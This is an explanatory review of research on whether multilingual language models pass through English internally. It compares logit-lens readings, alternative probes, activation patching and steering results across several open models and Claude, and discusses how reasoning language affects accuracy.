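# Do multilingual language models reason in English? Evidence on a latent English pivot

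## What language can be read from a model's middle layers?

A multilingual language model can continue text in many languages, although its training text is usually spread very unevenly among them. Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, is typical. Its training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet it can complete a Chinese sentence. Users of such English-centric models often get better answers in other languages by translating the prompt into English first, which is an explicit pivot. The latent English pivot is the hypothesis that the models do something similar on their own, passing through English, or something close to it, in their layers.

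A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (Llama-2 has 32,000). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the current vector. The vector being updated is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row per token, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

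The vector keeps the same length all the way up, so nothing stops a researcher from taking the vector h at layer 20 and computing

softmax(U·h)

as though layer 20 were the last (after the rescaling the model normally applies at the end). This is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. It gives the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the final one, which is roughly right near the top of the stack and gets worse further down.

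Suppose the lens turns up English words while a model works in Chinese. Quite different things could be going on.

- **Translation into English words.** The model converts the input to English, works on it there and converts the result back. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, describe a version of this under the name Multilingual Workflow hypothesis. It predicts middle-layer vectors that look much like the vectors for English words.
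- **A concept space that leans towards English.** The middle layers represent meaning apart from the words of any one language, but the meanings sit closer to English words because the model saw so much English. The English word should then top the lens's list while making up little of the vector, and the lean should change with the training mix. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that Llama-3's vectors are often closest to English tokens for arithmetic and computer code as well as for Chinese text, which is easier to picture as a nearest label than as translation.
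- **A language-neutral space.** There is no lean, and the English words come from the tool. A probe that bypasses the vocabulary should find no preference for English. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, point to models that do better in other languages than in English on some tasks, an odd result if everything has to pass through English.

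A concept space that leans toward English is hard to distinguish from a neutral one, since both represent meaning outside any particular language. Much of the dispute is about whether the lean toward English is in the model or comes from the lens used to read its middle layers.

### The Llama-2 experiments

The question in this form goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). They quote a news report's claim that a language model "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". To test this, they ran the logit lens on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

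A token found in a middle layer identifies a language only if it belongs to just one. The token "an", for example, could be English, French or German. The researchers therefore wanted prompts with one obvious next token that belongs to a single language. Chinese suited them best because many one-character Chinese words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. They kept 139 whose English translation is also a single token. They then repeated the tests with German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation, such as French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph".

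The experiments used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four words with their translations, then a fifth without one. The repetition task has the same layout, but the model only has to copy the word. The cloze task gives a short definition with the word blanked out, such as a definition of "ball" as something people use to play soccer and basketball. The lens, applied at the last token of each prompt, gave the probabilities of the correct word and its English equivalent at each layer.

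When a French-to-Chinese prompt ends with "fleur" and an open quotation mark, the right continuation is 花, and the last layer of the 7B model ranks it first. In the middle layers, the lens gives "flower", although the prompt contains no English. The French word does not appear in the earlier layers, and across the translation tasks, the answer's probability in the input language stayed at zero throughout.

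The averages follow the same course in all three sizes. On translation and cloze, neither the Chinese word nor the English one gets any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, English shoots up and then declines while Chinese slowly grows, and Chinese spikes over the last five layers. For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, the authors divide the stack into three phases:

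| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to random guessing. An entropy of 1–2 bits is as uncertain as a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

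Token energy measures how much of a vector affects the next-token scores. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 dimensions, and the unembedding responds mainly to the part of a vector that points the same way as its rows. The rest barely affects the scores, though later layers can still use it. To calculate token energy, one takes the cosine of the angle between the vector and each token's row, averages the squared cosines, divides by the same average computed among the rows themselves, and takes the square root. A value of 100% would mean that the vector aligns with the token rows as closely as a typical token's row does.

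In layers 41–70, English words rank highest but token energy is low, meaning that most of the vector has little to do with any next word. The energy jumps only when Chinese words overtake the English ones. If the model had simply encoded the word "flower" by layer 50, the energy should have risen at that point. Wendler and colleagues conclude, mainly from this evidence, that the middle layers work in a concept space. The vector there represents a meaning, along with context and the language to answer in, and English words happen to be the nearest tokens. The last layers turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard the rest. On this account, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

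That seems a good argument against the crudest version of the translation hypothesis, but a weaker one against milder versions, because a vector could contain the English word as one component among many and still have low token energy. The middle layers also seem to favour English as a language, beyond the English word for the concept at hand. In a two-dimensional map of the vectors' paths, the English answers to all the prompts formed a cluster, and the paths crossed it before reaching the Chinese cluster. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked function words, the small grammatical words of a language. On prompts from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English-only function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Function words hardly name concepts, so nearness in meaning cannot easily explain that rise, though some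 of it could be an echo of the prompt, since the source language was English.

The researchers who ran the Llama-2 tests acknowledge that they are narrow, covering only single words in toy tasks. The logit lens also misses any part of the vector that is irrelevant to predicting the next token, which is most of the vector according to their own energy measurements.

Tokenization may also affect whether English comes first. In the Chinese repetition task, Chinese rises together with English or even ahead of it, whereas in German, French and Russian, English comes first. One possible explanation offered in the paper is that going through English is less necessary when the target word is a single token. All the Chinese words were single tokens, against 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. This is plausible, but the Estonian results in the paper's appendix don't fit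 it well. Estonian is a low-resource language, and only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token in Llama-2, yet on the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. The English phase returned in translation into Estonian, so copying a word already in the prompt may be different from having to find one. Mistral-7B, from another developer, gave results consistent with Llama-2's.

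### The same vectors under other probes

All of this evidence depends on one method of reading the vectors. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) changed the method but kept the vectors the same, testing up to twelve models and 27 languages. For the main comparison, they used exam questions in ten languages other than English and looked at positions in the middle of the question, where no single next word is correct.

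They tried three probes. First, they used the raw logit lens to decode short continuations from a middle layer and identified the language with an automatic classifier. They then did the same with the tuned lens, which adds a correction at each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. The third probe is geometric and doesn't use the vocabulary. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors that sentences in each language produce at a given layer, then computes which language's distribution a new vector most probably belongs to.

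The raw logit lens showed the most English. The tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question, and the geometric probe also favoured that language. The raw lens and the geometric probe differed most between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

Defenders of the pivot can reply that the tuned lens hides the English signal. It is trained to reproduce the model's final output, so if that output is Chinese, it learns to convert an English signal into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues had already rejected the tuned lens for this reason, and Bayazit and colleagues accept that the problem may explain part of what they observed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found the same fault on prompts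 with an unspoken intermediate step, where the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

That reply does not work against the geometric probe, but the geometric probe has its own bias. It is trained on vectors from text in each language, so it may pick up the script or other traces of the input. A vector could keep traces of the Turkish sentence it came from while the answer forming in it is nearest to an English word, and then both probes would be right about different parts of the same vector. Bayazit and colleagues lean towards this kind of reading. The geometric probe still finds a pronounced but temporary swing to English in Aya-23, a model that Cohere trained for 23 languages. In Llama-2 the swings go partly to English and partly to other languages, and in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, they go almost entirely to other languages.

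Results from the raw lens also vary by model. On translation tasks with English as neither source nor target, Llama-2 often kept substantial probability on the English word. Aya-23 did so less, and Apertus less still, with the target language rising earlier. Trinley and colleagues also found English strongest in Aya-23, but alongside other languages. For example, when the model translated from English to Chinese, Japanese tokens appeared in layers 20 to 27. These results fit a training-dependent bias toward English better than a fixed process of translating into English.

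The language a lens shows can also depend on the text used to fit it. The Anthropic group's Jacobian lens estimates how changing a middle-layer vector would alter the model's later output, averaged over a large set of texts. When a Chinese prompt asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small", this lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, and applied both to the same vectors. For a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese-fitted lens gave 伦敦. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting a lens on new text in the same language changed the top token on only 1–10%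 of prompts.

He and colleagues also broke the unembedding's rows into shared component directions, which they call features. At that layer of the Qwen model, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, yet the same feature contributed most to both tokens on 75%. This is roughly what one would expect if the vector held a concept and the lens supplied the word. But among all the Qwen readings where the top tokens differed, the leading feature was the same in only 44%. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But it depends on the unembedding, where Bayazit and colleagues find a stronger English bias.

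Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot tell which probe is right, or whether any of them is. Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so there is no known answer to check a probe against. They also only read the vectors, whereas experiments with activation patching and steering vectors alter them.

### Models trained heavily on Japanese

If English leads in Llama-2's middle layers because most of its training text was English, Japanese should lead in a model trained mostly on Japanese. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three 13-billion-parameter models in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* About 0.1% of Llama-2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on text that was 48.6% Japanese and 45.8% English. Because Japanese words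 often take several tokens, the researchers scored each whole word by multiplying the lens probabilities of its successive tokens.

On Japanese cloze questions, Llama-2's middle layers again showed English. Swallow's showed both English and Japanese, and LLM-jp-3's showed mainly Japanese, with very little English. Chinese and Arabic models gave broadly similar results. The French model Lucie-7B sometimes put more probability on English words than on French ones, which the paper attributes to words that exist in both languages.

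When Llama-2 translates the French word "préparation" into Chinese, its middle layers decode to "prepar", the beginning of an English word. LLM-jp-3's middle layers decode to the Japanese word 準備 before the model produces the Chinese 准备, and English is hardly involved. The Japanese signal was stronger in earlier layers when the source language was close to Japanese, and in later layers when the target language was. If there is a pivot here, it is whichever heavily trained language is closest to the languages being translated. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also reports that switching from the latent language to the target language changed only a small share of the vector's dimensions. This is consistent with the meaning staying the same while a language marker changes.

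The language decoded from a model's layers varies between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a Japanese-trained reasoning model whose early layers already decode to Japanese tokens on an English science question, while Qwen-3, a Chinese model, shows many Chinese tokens. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, not causal.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 had English as the answer in its middle layers, gave some weight to Japanese in later layers, and finally answered 英語, "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 settled on 日本語, "Japanese", much earlier. This English signal differs from the one for "flower" because the content of the answer is American, not just its wording. However, it may result less from a detour through English than from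 a lack of Japanese training data, since a model that has read almost no Japanese has little reason to assume that "our country" is Japan. The set of 49 questions is also small.

The models also differ in vocabulary size, which complicates the comparison. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow has 43,176, and the LLM-jp version in the 2024 study has 96,867. A larger vocabulary can give more Japanese words their own token, and scoring a word split into several tokens involves several multiplications, which can lower its score. Some of the extra Japanese could therefore come from the tokens available to the lens rather than from a change in how the model computes. Separating these explanations would require models with the same training text and different vocabularies, or the reverse, but the models in the Japanese comparison differ in both.

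## Does the English signal help to produce the answer?

Finding an English word in a middle layer does not show that the model uses it. The directions for "flower" and 花 probably overlap, since they mean the same thing, so a vector on its way to producing Chinese 花 could score well for "flower" even if no later layer responds to the English part. Researchers can test this by changing the vector while the model is running and checking the output. If they replace "flower" with "tree" in the vector and the model then writes the Chinese word for tree, later layers must have been using something in the part that changed. If the model still writes 花, the English word was probably a by-product.

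The overlap makes even a successful intervention hard to interpret. Swapping two English words also changes whatever they share with their Chinese counterparts, and that shared part may have caused the effect.

### Steering with English vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences, whereas earlier work had used single words. They had four models (Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B) write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the models' layers. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English words for *du* and *le*.

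That pattern held more widely. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while prepositions and determiners rarely did, at least in Aya and Llama. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first was 41% in Aya, 55% in Llama, 69% in Mixtral and 71% in Gemma. Of the four languages, Mandarin gives the most reliable count because it shares no spellings with English.

These are still lens readings, so Schut and colleagues also tried steering. A steering vector for "love", for example, is the model's internal vector for "love" minus its vector for "hate". Adding it to the residual stream pushes the output towards love. They built topic vectors from example sentences in each language and added them while the model wrote. They counted a sentence as a success if it contained the target word and was not repetitive or nonsensical. Vectors built from English sentences generally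 worked best, even better than those built from the language the model was writing in. If the space were language-neutral, they argue, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

This argument assumes that sentences in every language give an equally good estimate of the concept. A model that has read far more English than Dutch probably represents English sentences more precisely, so an English vector could be a more accurate estimate of a language-neutral concept. The vectors for a given topic were fairly similar across languages, though each also had a language-specific part. In another test, Schut and colleagues blended a model's internal vectors for the same question about a capital city in two languages. Accuracy barely fell, which suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separable, but the models tended to answer in English.

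### Moving a concept between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested that separation with activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They gave Llama-2 7B two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the book prompt into the same place in the lemon run, at one layer, and let the lemon run continue. The answer depended on the layer:

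- At layers 0–11, the model still wrote 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon".
- At layers 12–16, it wrote *limone*, Italian for "lemon".
- At later layers, it wrote *libro*, Italian for "book".

So by layer 12 the vector holds the language of the answer, but not yet the concept. Copying it into the lemon run changes the answer's language from Chinese to Italian, while the concept "lemon" still comes from that run's own prompt. A few layers later the vector holds the concept as well. The researchers found this pattern on average over 200 pairs of prompts.

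The order alone doesn't show that concepts are independent of language. The model might keep a specifically German version of "book" and have separate machinery for turning German words into Italian ones. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues used averages. If the vector for a word is roughly a concept part plus a language part,

z(word) = z(concept) + z(language),

then averaging the vectors for "book" across several languages leaves the concept part intact and blurs only the language part. If the two are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate.

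Researchers averaged a model's vectors for the word "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then replaced the vectors at the French word for "lemon" with the result, from a chosen layer upwards. The model wrote "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when the vector came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages gave no such gain, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages. Five other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23 8B, showed the same improvement. A model could also define the concept from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

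This is good evidence against separate machinery for each pair of languages, but much weaker evidence against a latent English pivot. None of these prompts contained any English text, but if the model had converted all five words to English "book" in its early layers, the five vectors would have shared that English word, and averaging would have preserved it as well as it would a language-neutral concept. The experiment shows that the concept can be separated from its input language, but not whether what remains is neutral or leans towards English. It also makes the alternative reading of the steering result more plausible, because it suggests that a concept vector from any one language is noisy and that a more accurate estimate works better.

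Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts and wonder how a model would represent a word like *Waldeinsamkeit*, German for the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also cite parallel work on factual recall in which the concept and the language entered the vector in the opposite order, so the order they found may be specific to the translation task.

Chen and colleagues argue that models think in no particular language. They separate neurons that are active in several languages from neurons exclusive to one, and argue that the shared neurons form a core that belongs to no language. This evidence is ambiguous in the same way as the averages, since a neuron that responds to both Thai and English could belong to a neutral concept or to one that leans towards English.

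### A switch to English in the middle layers

The most detailed evidence on the order of events comes from *Language Defaults Before Content*, by Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo. They looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English and badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then reran the bad translation, replacing the vector at the last token of the prompt, at a single layer, with one from the good run. Every prompt ended with the name of the target language and a colon, so this position had the same role in both runs. The edit applied only while the model was producing the first token of its translation.

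A patch like this could help because the donor vector carries the meaning of the passage, or only because it carries an instruction such as "write English". To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer compared four donors:

- **Matched:** the vector from the good run on the same passage.
- **Shuffled:** the vector from a good run on a different passage.
- **Mean:** the average vector over all the good runs.
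- **Mean difference:** the average good-run vector minus the average bad-run vector, added to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

If the matched donor works better than the others, the patch must have transferred the meaning of the passage. If all four donors work equally well, the patch has supplied only something that the good runs have in common.

Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. In six comparisons, the good run was translating into English and the bad run into another language. Patching did very little before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, with no measurable difference between donors from the right passage and donors from other passages. The gain in similarity to the correct English translation, measured by overlapping characters and words, rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with donors from the right passage and from 7.8 to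 28.5 with the others. Depending on the comparison, 68–94% of outputs ended up in English. The model still translated the right passage, presumably because later layers still got its content from earlier positions in the prompt.

The content of the answer arrived one layer later, at layer 17. In seven comparisons both runs translated into the same language, so the patch could only change what the translation said. At layer 17, matched donors improved the translations by 1.8 points and shuffled donors made them 2.4 points worse. The effect was clearer on multiple-choice reading questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With shuffled donors, it never exceeded about 0.26, roughly what guessing among four options would give. In this task, though, the patch at layer 17 may transfer little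 more than the choice of A, B, C or D. Because these letters are the same in every language, the reading questions can confirm when content arrives but not that English precedes it.

When the good run was translating into a language other than English, the switch mostly came at layers 22–24, and it worked less often. Patching turned 44% of Khmer outputs into Chinese, but only 12% of Norwegian Nynorsk outputs into Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs into Russian. The other two models showed the same order:

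| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the switch built up gradually over layers 10–13, and matched donors already had a small advantage in those layers, so the two stages are less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers carry a default English signal, which the model later overrides with the requested language. Their measurements look solid but don't quite support this conclusion. In all six comparisons used to show the switch, the donor run was prompted for English. It is not very surprising that a vector from a run about to write English can make another run write English. This doesn't show that a run prompted for Chinese carries an English signal at layer 16.

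The result with the mean-difference donor is arguably evidence against the idea that every run carries the same English signal at layer 16. This donor is the average vector from runs with English output minus the average vector from runs with output in other languages. The subtraction would cancel a signal that all runs shared equally, yet this donor switched the output to English about as well as the others did. So at that layer, runs with English output must already differ from the rest in a way that affects later layers. All runs could still carry a weak English default that is stronger in those with English output, but the experiment doesn't show that.

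It is also unclear whether the early switch is special to English. Qian and Scherrer group English with other widely used languages in the Latin script. Outside English, the donor output was in such a language in only two comparisons, one in German and one in Swedish, and the Swedish switch came late, perhaps because Swedish was competing with closely related Nynorsk. When Dumas and colleagues patched Llama-2, the model switched from Chinese to Italian before the concept arrived, with no English involved. If the model sets its output language early, at least when that language is common in the training text, that would explain both results without any detour through English.

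The supporting check uses the logit lens, so the dispute over probes applies to it too. Its timing is also awkward, because the English function words it detected on Nynorsk prompts had barely appeared by layer 16, where the switch happens, and peaked only at layer 22, well after content had arrived. Latin script in general rose sooner, from a probability of 0.56 at layer 16 to 0.94 at layer 19. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23. This suggests that the model settles on Russian later than on English. A more direct test of the default would be to block whatever happens around layer 24 when the model is asked for Russian and see whether English comes out.

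Researchers have also looked for the language switch in features, the labelled components into which a trained tool breaks up a vector. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments on Gemma, replacing the whole vector with a donor's put 76–97% of outputs into English, but adding and removing the features tied to the two languages left the figure at 0–5%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that changing a small set of language features in the final layers did change the output language in models retrained on different proportions of English. The results may be compatible, since Qian and Scherrer edited a single position, mostly in earlier layers, and they warn that a signal missing there may be elsewhere in the model. The retrained models also shared internal circuits across languages for equivalent questions, and the training mix affected what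 they shared.

### Swapping words inside Claude

Most of these experiments used open models that are small by current standards. The evidence on frontier models comes mainly from Anthropic, whose *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered one for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore depend less on separate processing for each language, but the shared features could belong to either a language-neutral space or one that leans towards English.

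The company's Jacobian lens allows a test closer to the flower-and-tree one, because it gives each token a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far a vector pointed along two of these directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. When they swapped English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" on the Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", Claude's answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long").

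An edit made with English words changed a Chinese answer. In that example the lens also showed the English word "Chinese", apparently marking the language to answer in. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that the English signal helps to produce the answer. However, it comes from one prompt, and the overlap problem still applies, since the direction for "big" may share much of its content with the direction for 大.

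The same experiments weaken one argument against the pivot. Wendler and colleagues found that little of a middle-layer vector relates to any next word, which makes the English words seem unimportant. Gurnee and colleagues also found that word directions explain no more than about 10% of the variation in Claude's vectors. However, they also split the internal vector for an unspoken intermediate step (such as "spider", when the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has) into a small part built from word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. A small part of the vector can therefore decide the answer, though this test doesn't show which language that part belongs to.

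In another swap, the researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked to name the language, Claude said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from *Hola* to *Bonjour*. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The results were nearly the same across eight passages. The model seems to use the word "Spanish" when it has to reason or report about the language, and something else to write in it. So if English words have a role in non-English tasks, it is probably larger in working out an answer than in producing ordinary sentences.

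Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) reports that the multilingual results held up there, both for reading the internal words and for swapping them. Nanda thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that Claude represents things in English by default, but worries that the English readings could be spurious. The vectors for English words and their translations probably point in similar directions and differ mainly by a language component. English tokens may also have longer vectors in the unembedding because they are more common, which would push them up any ranked list. Nanda expects Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and English. The replication is an imperfect test of this because Nanda's group fitted the lens on 25 passages from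 the Pile, a mostly English collection, and a lens fitted on English text tends to give English words, as He and colleagues have shown.

Even so, on ambiguous English sentences, such as puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, this lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence". When the group subtracted the directions for these tokens, Qwen became worse at recognising the kind of text in the prompt. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it normally pointed out the pun, but after the subtraction it praised the nutritional value of eggs. These results are preliminary. The group picked the prompts by hand, subtracting the directions at a single position had no effect, and removing them altogether had little effect.

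If the effect is real, a model can use an internal signal that reads as Chinese while handling English text. Nanda's explanation is that Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for these phrases, and that the lens can show only single tokens. Nanda suspects that English-centric models form the same concepts but have no single tokens for them. On that view, even when a concept affects the output, the language it appears in depends partly on which language has a single token for it.

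## Does a leaning towards English make output in other languages worse?

In languages other than English, a model may give a wrong answer, reply in the wrong language, or write text that sounds translated from English. A latent English pivot could contribute to all three, since converting into English and back can lose information. But a shortage of training text could cause the same problems, which makes the pivot's effect hard to test. A model trained on little Swahili will misinterpret more Swahili questions, and it may also represent Swahili partly through English for the same reason. Bad answers and an English lean would then occur together without the lean causing the bad answers. Comparisons between languages are therefore weak evidence about whether the lean does harm. More useful experiments change the lean without changing the training data, or train two models on the same material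 in different languages.

### When the answer forms

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can cut the text short and see whether the model already has the answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this in 11 languages with three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They began the reasoning with a phrase in the language of the question, to keep the model in that language. Then they cut the reasoning off at different points, keeping anywhere from none of it to all of it, and made the model give a numerical answer immediately.

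Let a(r) be the share of problems the model solves when it sees a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) the share of those solved problems where the answer already stands in the visible text. The latent reasoning score is

∫₀¹ a(r)·(1 − g(r)) dr,

which is the share of problems solved before the answer appears in writing, averaged over all the places to cut. The problems came from MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems, and from AIME, a much harder American competition. The 32-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

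| Language | MGSM: average accuracy | MGSM: latent reasoning score | AIME: average accuracy | AIME: latent reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

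On the easy problems, the model often reaches the answer well before writing it, but much less often in Swahili and Telugu. Larger models score higher, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.08 in Swahili. On AIME, the model rarely reaches the answer early in any language, so those problems are of little use for comparing languages.

Some of the early answers are probably memorised. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem that the models had solved without any reasoning, and the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. But when they reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the largest model still solved at least 76% of them in every language, so memory of the exact wording can't fully explain the early answers.

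Inside the models, the logit lens showed the correct number rising in the ranking in much the same way in all 11 languages. This can't reveal an English pivot, because the digits are the same in every language. To look for one, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for the same problem in English and in another language. Vectors for high-resource languages such as German were close to the English ones even when the answer was wrong. Thai vectors were closer when the answer was right, and Swahili vectors were further away in both cases. The researchers take this as a sign of an English-centred pathway. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show that English is the centre, and the German and English vectors could both be close to something neutral.

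The languages with the worst answers were the ones furthest from English, the opposite of what one would expect if closeness to English made answers worse. This doesn't show that closeness helps, since plentiful training text could explain both the closeness and the good answers.

Perhaps the harm comes from switching between languages inside the model, whichever they are. Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tried to provoke such switches by padding questions with long passages about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture. They used the logit lens to score how steady the latent language remained in the later layers. With English questions and English padding, a steadier latent language correlated with better answers in LLM-jp-3 (absolute correlation 0.97) and with worse answers in Google's Gemma 3 (0.98). Each correlation uses only five data points,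 and Gemma's steadiness score barely changed across them. On Japanese and Chinese questions, Gemma and Qwen2.5 got almost nothing right. The results give no good reason to think that a model must keep to one latent language, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, changed the vectors directly. At each layer they averaged a model's vectors for each language and split these averages into a shared part and a set of directions along which the languages differ. They then removed those directions from the vector at the last token of the question:

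ĥ = h − λPh,

where P keeps only the part of h that lies along the language directions, and λ sets how much of it to remove. They did this in the middle layers and restored the language components higher up, so that the model could still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. Gains were often larger on commonsense questions, where Qwen-2.5-7B went from 68% to 74%. In that model, the removal also moved the vectors for other languages towards the English ones, including the Chinese vectors, even though Qwen is a Chinese model. When the researchers removed too much, the models started answering in English.

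This is the best evidence on accuracy, because the training data stays the same throughout. It counts against the idea that leaning towards English makes answers worse, since answers improved as the vectors moved closer to English. But it doesn't show that English itself helps, because Qwen-2.5-7B also improved on the English commonsense questions, from 73% to 78%, while the English vectors hardly moved. Part of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from removing details of wording that interfere with reasoning in any language.

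### Reasoning written in English or in the user's language

Developers, and sometimes users, can choose the language in which a model writes its reasoning. By default it is mostly English. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-4.7 wrote 93–100% of its reasoning on competition maths in English for most input languages. One exception was a large Qwen-3 model, which in one test always reasoned in the language of the question.

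Forcing a model out of English usually costs accuracy, as the subtitle of *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) announces. The cost depends on the method and on the language:

- **A short opening phrase.** In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), starting the reasoning with a word such as "D'accord" was enough to keep a model in the user's language, except in Swahili, with only a small loss of accuracy. Training the model to stay in that language cost more, especially in low-resource languages.
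- **German documents.** *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) looked at German questions about German texts, where German reasoning ought to have an advantage. In one example, it kept the umlaut in the river name Südask, which English reasoning dropped. Overall, forced German reasoning came closer to the model's usual English reasoning but did not beat it.
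- **Translated reasoning.** *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models usually did better with Swahili or Telugu reasoning after someone had translated it into English. The steps were meant to be the same, so the models seem to make better use of reasoning they can read in English.

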